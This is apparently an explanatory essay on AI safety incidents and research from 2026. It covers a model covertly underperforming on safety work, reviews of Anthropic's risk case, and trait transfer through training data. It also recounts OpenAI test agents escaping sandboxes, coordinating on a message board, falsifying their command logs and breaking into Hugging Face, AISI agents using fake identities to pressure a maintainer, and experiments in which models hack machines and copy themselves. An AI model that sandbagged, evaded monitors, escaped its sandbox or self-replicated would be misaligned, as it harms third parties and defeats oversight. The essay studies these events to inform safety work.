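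This makes the finding less sinister but not much less worrying. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks a surprise like this shows that developers don't understand their models well enough to begin a self-improvement loop. An overcautious model could have told its users what it wouldn't do. Because Astra didn't, its users could have concluded that a safety method didn't work when Astra hadn't tried very hard.

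The study shows that ordinary training can produce a fault that slows the search for faults. It doesn't show that Astra would sabotage its successor or that it preferred future models to be misaligned. If capabilities research proceeds at full speed while safety research gets worse help, developers' ability to check models will fall further behind what the models can do. However, the 40% shortfall applies to OpenAI's test tasks, and nobody has measured the effect on safety research as a whole.

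OpenAI discovered the fault because people were using Astra for work they understood, noticed when it stopped making sense, and had another model to compare it with. A closed loop would have no such people. The matched test would also pass a model that underperformed equally on both kinds of research.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk case

Anthropic tries to establish in advance that its models won't cause a catastrophe. In August, it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

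Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It also argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, partly because earlier models didn't. If a model did have it, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The case therefore depends heavily on the models being weak or well aligned.

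In October, METR's staff examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

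METR's agreement is limited support because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They didn't have the extensive access given to the METR team that measured the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during that process.

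If models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, which is the reason METR gave for the low risk, they become less safe as they improve. Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Better alignment could make up for this. But if the assessment methods can't reliably detect a higher risk, Anthropic could rate the risk low again next year when it no longer is.

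A separate part of the risk report covers the danger that AI speeds up research too much. In its May review, METR found that the February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer informative because the models scored too high on them.

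Anthropic gets much of this criticism because it publishes detailed arguments and lets outsiders examine them. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the agents that companies use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot covered one month, and models have changed a good deal since then.

### Faults that pass to the next model

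An undetected fault matters more if the next model inherits it. Developers routinely train models on text written by other models, and the obvious precaution is to filter out the bad examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering is enough.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same underlying model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

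The explanation lies in the weights. A teacher is a starting model whose weights have moved slightly in some direction. If a student starts from the same weights and takes a small training step towards imitating the teacher's output, its own weights move at least partly in the same direction, or at worst sideways:

(change in student's weights) · (change in teacher's weights) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes number by number and adding up the results, so a positive total means they point in broadly the same direction. Cloud, Le and colleagues prove this for a single small step on any data, which is why the content of the numbers hardly matters.

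The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so a new model that a company trains from fresh random weights shouldn't pick up its predecessor's traits this way. The danger is greater when a company repeatedly retrains the same base model on data from the model's earlier versions, which is a cheap way to run a self-improvement loop.

Faults can also spread in more ordinary ways, such as when a model that designs its successor's training tasks or grades its answers rewards its own bad habits. OpenAI found that the gap in Astra's safety work grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automatic graders gave covertly reduced help a better score than either an open refusal or the full work. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the increase, but this kind of error could carry over if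 the next model trained with the same grader.

Suppose each new generation has a 20% chance of developing a serious fault, and every missed fault persists. If audits catch 90% of these faults, the chance that at least one gets through in five generations is about 10%. If audits catch only half, it's 41%. An inherited fault could raise these odds if it also weakens the model's work on the next audit, as Astra's caution might have done.

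### Reasons to think people can keep up

Good traits might carry over too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. They found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma, so the model seems to have learned something more general than the right answers. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

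This is probably the most encouraging evidence, because a self-improving AI would constantly meet situations its developers hadn't anticipated. But Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. And if excessive caution explains Astra's poor work on safety research, some training carried over too broadly. Developers need to control how training generalises, but can't yet do so reliably.

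Lindsey is more hopeful about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. They might reveal a reason for holding back that never appears in the model's written reasoning, information that OpenAI's monitors lacked. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. It has also shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

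Developers can also repair some faults once they know about them. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with one training dataset from Astra, the model's safety work improved and the gap disappeared. This isn't a normal way to train a model, and the result didn't prove that the dataset was responsible, but it suggests that finding a fault may be harder than fixing it.

Using AI to help check work could let a few people supervise much more of it. This help will probably be least reliable for judging whether a research direction is sensible or whether a summary leaves something out. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might help, since it's less likely to share the faults of the model being checked.

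Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks this can keep people in control if well-aligned AI systems stay ahead of misaligned ones, but he doesn't think we're on track for that. His approach would also need a limit on how fast AI progresses, and thezvi notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

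## Incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to realize that the intruders were its own agents. No other incident of this kind is as well documented. Both companies published accounts, and Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could cut non-public details from the resulting report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it cut nothing important to their conclusions.

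### A hacking test with impossible questions

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves the agent got in. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages.

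To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the separate reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought already covered many of the company's training runs, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they didn't cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

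About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Persistence suited this test poorly because some of its problems have no solution. The test included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the problems the agents later discussed with each other.

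### From notes to a break-in

Agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory on May 12, when one in a training run asked whether anyone had a file it needed. By May 26, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. On June 26 they gained administrator rights over it, and on July 4 they sent it so much traffic that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the notes, and restarted its security tests on July 7.

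Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on July 8. They had a new message board by that evening, and 53 agents had posted on it within three hours of the first message. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within four hours the agents had a way to produce the flag for any problem without solving it. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to find out how the program worked and how to fool it.

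This became a fairly organised research project. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances. Agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they had run, and did so in at least 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this, but they can't rule out subtler cases.

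The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier attempts at the test. On July 10, one agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users already exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. Early the next day, agents found a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers handled uploaded data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on one of those servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

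Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and many were seeking both. But the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents sort them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken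 part in the attack, and it often took on the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

### How people noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company caught the intrusion with a language model that sorts through security signals. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked the staff's requests to analyse the attack, because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

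By July 13, however, most of the attacking agents had already stopped. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Nobody knows what would have happened that weekend if those agents had kept working.

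OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The people who handled the outage in early July didn't realise what the notes meant. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

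OpenAI found the answer because agents had also been attacking it. On July 19 they took administrator control of one of its research clusters, and an alert that day led staff to the test. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

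### The damage and the press figures

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline from the company, which recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem connected to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and a change the agents proposed to its private code never went live.

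The damage was small mainly because of what the agents were looking for. Their access would have let them do much more, at a company whose models many others download and run. A swarm with the same access that aimed to tamper with those models could have harmed people with no connection to ExploitGym.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the right number of agents but wrongly reports that the attack lasted six days, which is roughly the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. The figure of 1,200 agents, which also appears in the press, is the number that used the message board, and about 500 of those didn't join the attack.

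Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on July 28 OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models. But OpenAI's August report describes such behaviour on July 19, when agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights over Artifactory.

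### Other incidents in the same months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between July 25 and July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents then acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers out of its systems.

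The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. They created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The attempts failed, and the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports no known real-world harm. The fake identities are still worrying because OpenAI's agents had not gone that far. When one of them proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering.

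Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into systems during security tests. These break-ins are separate from the AISI case, which also involved Anthropic models.

In another case, agents used an old public wiki as a message board. This may not require breaking into anything, but the Hugging Face attack also grew out of an exchange of notes. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

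Two other OpenAI incidents are easy to confuse with the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described on July 20 how a pre-release model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In September, OpenAI paused training after an agent reached the internet. This was separate from the pause it had announced over the summer, when it stopped some reinforcement learning to strengthen its security. The September incident suggests that OpenAI hadn't closed every route to the internet but had become more willing to stop, since in June it had let a test continue after a more serious warning.

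### Negligence or misalignment?

The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame lax security and badly designed training rewards for what happened at OpenAI. Amodei answers that the problem is bigger than one company's failure because similar incidents have happened across the industry.

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI's security was lax. It gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service that could reach the internet. It left its monitors off, did not act on the June alert and restarted the test with the same service still connected. Agents were back online within about a day. OpenAI would hardly have set up the test this way if it had expected its agents to attack the systems around them.

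But weak security explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to or why they carried on after noting that the attack was outside their task. Most employees wouldn't burgle the building next door just because a door was unlocked. The agents were misaligned, even if better security would have made their behaviour harmless.

Even if Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right about the rewards, that doesn't count against misalignment, because faulty rewards are one of the main ways a model becomes misaligned. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards for cheating during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. The training process scored this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common over one of the training runs that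 contributed to the research model, and so did serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents.

The remaining disagreement is about how far the problem extends. The AISI case supports Amodei, since a different organisation ran the test and another company's model took most of the actions. But the two tests had a lot in common. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had disabled some safeguards and hadn't explicitly told the agents what they couldn't do on the internet. If everyone tests hacking agents in permissive conditions, similar incidents could be evidence of carelessness across the field as well as a fault shared by its models.

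After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked its surroundings during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT, so the behaviour of test agents is a poor guide to that of the average customer's agent. The reduction is less reassuring for a swarm, because if 700 attackers became seven, one of them could still find a way in and post it for others to use. However, a message board with only seven users might never have attracted hundreds more.

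These safeguards also work only when an agent's operator uses them. Someone running an open-weight model can leave them out, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. He points out that the Morris worm, an early program that spread out of control across the internet, was also an experiment that escaped. A court could find a company reckless without deciding whether its model was misaligned.

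### How often this happens

The incidents prove that agents sometimes break into real systems without being told to, but they don't give a useful estimate of how often. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is less than 4% if the company launched at least 20,000. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board took part. The first figure is low partly because most agents never found the board, so it doesn't show that most would have refused to join.

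AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are about 8%, but they come from two hacking challenges with some filters turned off. Wider counts are even harder to interpret. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 AI incidents of every kind between May and July, a number that depends on what people notice and report. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. Many such violations, however, fall well short of breaking into another company.

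Most of the known break-ins happened during hacking tests, but an early case at OpenAI suggests that agents without a hacking task may also try to break into systems. On May 8, an agent with a spreadsheet to fill in couldn't open some files it needed because it had no internet access. It tried to get around the restriction by attacking Artifactory, but failed.

Other break-ins may have gone undetected or unreported. OpenAI took eleven days to notice that agents in the July test were online, and Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts missed a break-in. Both companies keep detailed records and have large security teams. A smaller developer, or a criminal group that lost control of its own agents, might never discover a break-in or might have no reason to report it.

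### Did any of the agents try to spread or persist?

OpenAI's agents tried to keep their access. They created administrator accounts, installed software in Artifactory that let them keep running commands, and placed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly checked for new instructions. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents also saved their findings on the board, so later agents could continue the work of those that had stopped.

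The agents persisted for the sake of a test score and showed little sign of trying to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that they expected to end their runs, and one got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, one of the remaining agents misread the error as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

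The agents moved from one server to another within Hugging Face, but they did not spread as a worm does. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an agent copying its own weights to another machine. The models ran in OpenAI's data centres throughout, and the agents sent commands from there. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents by shutting down the test. But it did not report until July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, and on July 29 it found one more version still in use.

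Defenders therefore never had to fight these agents for long. Hugging Face evicted them from machines it owned, after most had already stopped. The closest thing to a long fight was at OpenAI in early July, when staff closed one route to the internet and agents found another within about a day. This suggests that fixing flaws one at a time may not keep skilled agents out. But the agents got a second chance only because OpenAI restarted the test before it knew what it was dealing with.

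To survive a shutdown like OpenAI's, the more skilled swarm that Amodei has in mind would need to copy itself as well as break into outside systems.

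## Experiments on AI models that copy themselves between machines

A developer can switch off agents that run only on its own servers, though even that takes some work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging a single machine does not shut them down.

A copy is harder to shut down when it runs on someone else's hardware. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described this case to Ortutay (2026) for *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. An agent might rent chips from a cloud company, or run on chips whose owner doesn't know it's there. Its developer could then no longer unplug it, and the owner of the chips could do so only after noticing it. If the agent keeps copying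 itself, somebody has to find every copy to stop it.

### The abilities involved and the early tests

To replicate, an agent has to get computing power, copy its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. Researchers at Fudan University tested mainly the copying and starting. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, to clone themselves. Meta's model made a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. The models didn't have to break into anything, though, and copying files and starting programs are routine on a machine one already controls.

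*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AISI by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests all four abilities with 201 tasks. AISI found that models did well at getting compute, for example by navigating cloud companies' systems, but struggled to install themselves there and keep their access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that by December 2025, success on AISI's replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Scores on separate tasks can also overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole process. An agent that managed each of four steps 60% of the time would get through all four in only about 13% of attempts, if the steps were independent.

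AISI had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. In staged experiments, some models have tried to copy themselves without a direct order, for instance after researchers told them that a new model would replace them. The later tests of full replication tell the model to copy itself, so they measure only its ability to do so.

### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into another machine on a test network and leave a working copy of a model there. They had planted one easily exploited flaw in each target and given it no defences.

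| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

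The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Their scores measure their skill at the task, but no frontier model copied itself. Qwen3.6, a small model running on a single data-centre chip, did copy itself.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, including 77 of the larger Qwen model's 124 runs. Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can train it not to refuse. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that nobody has a robust way to stop such a model from acting as a worm.

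Breaking in was usually easier than copying the model. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs, but the helper agent it started found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Jack Clark describes another experiment with the opposite pattern, in which an agent exploited about 53% of the flaws it had identified, then copied itself successfully 88% of the time, using some ready-made tools for the copying. The weakness Palisade found may not last, because good tools can make up for it.

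Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They set up four machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to the small Qwen model on the first. It broke into the second and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on. After 2 hours and 41 minutes there were three new copies, and the researchers stopped the experiment. In separate lab runs with the larger model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% and then 6%. The targets also changed at each step, so the copies weren't necessarily worse than the original.

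A 33% success rate matters more for a replicator than for most software. With three attempts on similar machines, the agent would make one copy on average, and the number of copies grows as long as each makes more than one other before someone removes it. But trying again doesn't help much if the machines are properly secured. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in comments quoted by Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network to each new machine would give the agent away. The test was also easier because the targets had powerful chips that few machines on the internet have.

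### Anthropic's October experiments

Anthropic's post of October 12, 2026 is about replication without such chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the company had tested two parts of the problem separately.

One part was getting a model to run on whatever hardware is available. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model set up the necessary software on eight of nine types of hardware, including small hobbyist boards, Macs and specialised AI chips. Anthropic's researchers also got Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, to run across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

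To test the other part, spreading, Anthropic simulated eight Android devices in a data centre and left an entrance to each open. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in, got a model running on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. They had the option of asking a larger model for advice but couldn't make good use of it.

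GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, however. It has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. That isn't self-replication, since the installed model was not the one doing the work. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) could easily lead readers to conclude that the small models had spread, because it reports that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual tasks, and also that "the models" replicated across a simplified test network.

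Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, makes a similar complaint. He told Engadget that calling this self-replication is "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because Anthropic split a model across several devices. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordinating program on most machines and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders could then stop much of the botnet by finding the machines that run the AI.

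### The projection to the end of 2026

Based on how fast models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic projects that a model of up to 30 billion parameters could have the necessary ability by the end of 2026. The required score is presumably close to GLM-5.2's, since GLM-5.2 and stronger models passed the full test. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic expects that small models that carry their own weights from device to device will soon follow.

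The index measures general ability, which is only a rough guide to replication. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus went from 16% to 81% between two versions released three months apart. If small models make a similar jump, Anthropic's date could be about right or too late. But a small model might match GLM-5.2's overall score and still lose track during a long task on an unfamiliar device. Canal would have guessed the summer of 2027, but told Engadget that Anthropic may know things about current research that he doesn't. Bailey thinks self-replicating models will come but leaves open what form they'll take.

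Palisade's small Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, seems to have met the target already. Its task was easier, though, because each machine it broke into had a chip that could hold the whole model. Anthropic's projection concerns ordinary devices, which have less memory and vary more. Anyone could check the projection by repeating the eight-device test with each new small model to see whether it can finish without help. Passing still wouldn't show whether the model could get past real security controls, which Anthropic didn't test.

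### Would runaway agents find enough compute?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon because today's smart models "require massive data centers just to run them". Very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host one, so an escaped agent would have few places to run.

The memory that a model's weights take up shows the scale of the problem:

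memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes but can compress it to about half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so the 2 trillion parameters in the last row of the table is an assumption.

| Model | Memory at two bytes | Memory at half a byte | 80-gigabyte chips needed at two bytes |
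|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion) | about 1,490 GB | about 370 GB | 19 |
| Assumed frontier model (2 trillion) | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 50 |

These figures are minimums, since a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The boxes in Anthropic's experiment had 4 gigabytes each. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model could plausibly fit across a group of them, but the assumed frontier model would need at least 250 boxes constantly exchanging data.

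Anthropic's answer to the objection is to use small models and pool many devices, which gets around the memory problem but leaves the agents extremely slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of 15 boxes would take about a month to write a million tokens. The transcripts of OpenAI's agents in July often ran to millions of tokens, although part of that was text the agents had read. Anthropic also considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. Such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but together they would produce only as much output as about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip.

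Growth would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that Gemma, running on TV boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model working on a new host. An ordinary worm can infect a new machine within seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of total agent time, even at the 28 hours per device that the faster Qwen model might manage.

The plan is less hopeless than that suggests, because copies can work in parallel. Starting from one copy of Gemma, it takes about 17 doublings to reach 133,000 copies. If a copy spent 71 hours on each of the 15 boxes that its successor needs, the number of copies would double every 44 days and the fleet would take about two years to build. If 71 hours were enough for all 15 boxes, the fleet would take about 50 days. Both calculations assume that targets never run out and nobody cleans any devices.

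Pooling also makes each copy fragile. Suppose every box has a 1% chance of dropping out on any given day, perhaps because its owner unplugs it. A group of 15 would lose a member about once a week, and a copy that takes 44 days to reproduce would usually break down first unless it kept finding replacements. The network would also have to transfer gigabytes of weights and keep its members in constant contact, which Tom's Hardware expects would make it very easy to detect. At the speeds Anthropic measured, a replicator running only on TV boxes looks more likely to die out than to take over much of the internet.

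Agents don't have to run on TV boxes, though. They could rent chips with stolen or earned money, as Aguirre suggests, and the models in RepliBench did best at getting compute. They could also break into data centres. Anthropic's experiments didn't show a model replicating through commercial data centres, but OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's research clusters in July. I think Thickstun has a strong objection to the idea of millions of copies of a frontier model running, but a much weaker one to a few hundred, because those might fit in a small part of one poorly monitored data centre.

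### Exaggeration or fair warning?

Ciaran Martin, who accused the post of "vendor exaggeration", also told Global News that it was an interesting technical paper, but that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". The TV-box results support him. The GLM-5.2 results fit his view less well. GLM-5.2 spread a model across the simulated network almost every time, although it needed an unsecured way in and a server of its own.

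Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, accepted that these were controlled tests but was more concerned about a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the post made more sense as a hypothetical than as a prediction. She said the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Ji's reading fits the experiments best, since each shows a component of a replicator under favourable conditions.

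Anthropic filed to go public two weeks after the post, so it's reasonable to ask whether the warning was marketing. Canal thinks AI companies are more likely worried about each other's recklessness. Anthropic's policy on autonomous replication has been inconsistent. Air and colleagues note that its 2026 safety policy removed this ability from those that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI had also stopped treating it as a condition for releasing a model.

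The remedies in the post are fairly modest. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict them to a short list of safe websites until they fix the problem. It also points to the UK's ban on easily guessed default passwords. Bailey agrees that ordinary security work is the right response, because even a misbehaving agent will struggle against well-secured devices.

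### A small model that spreads and a swarm that plans

Public discussion tends to merge two different dangers. The October post, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, describes a slow "digital slime mold" running on insecure devices, and separately a powerful model that rapidly breaches data centres. The slime mould would be hard to remove completely but not very clever. Copies of the powerful model could plan an attack on well-defended systems, but they would depend on scarce chips that their owners can switch off.

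The scenario Amodei warned about in September requires a swarm that has the skill of a frontier model and can persist without a data centre. The October experiments only weakly support his warning, because they show that such persistence might become possible for models far less capable than the ones he was worried about.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that self-sustaining rogue agents could be extremely difficult to detect and counter, but calls this more speculative than people misusing such agents. The warning is more plausible for a skilled agent on a few rented servers than for millions of TV boxes passing gigabytes to each other. However, the skilled agent would also leave fewer copies for defenders to remove.

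Self-improving AI would help the small model by fitting more ability into the same number of parameters. Anthropic's projection is based on this trend, and faster research could speed it up. But the small models in these tests came from Alibaba and Google, so an acceleration inside Anthropic would matter only as its methods spread to developers who publish their weights. The infected devices themselves could contribute very little to improving the models. Bailey notes that a botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour the way some worms do, which Anthropic didn't attempt, and that the equivalent of 40 data-centre chips scattered over home connections would be poorly suited to training. Copies in Anthropic's tests did get better at setting up new devices by leaving notes for their successors, but their weights stayed the same, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

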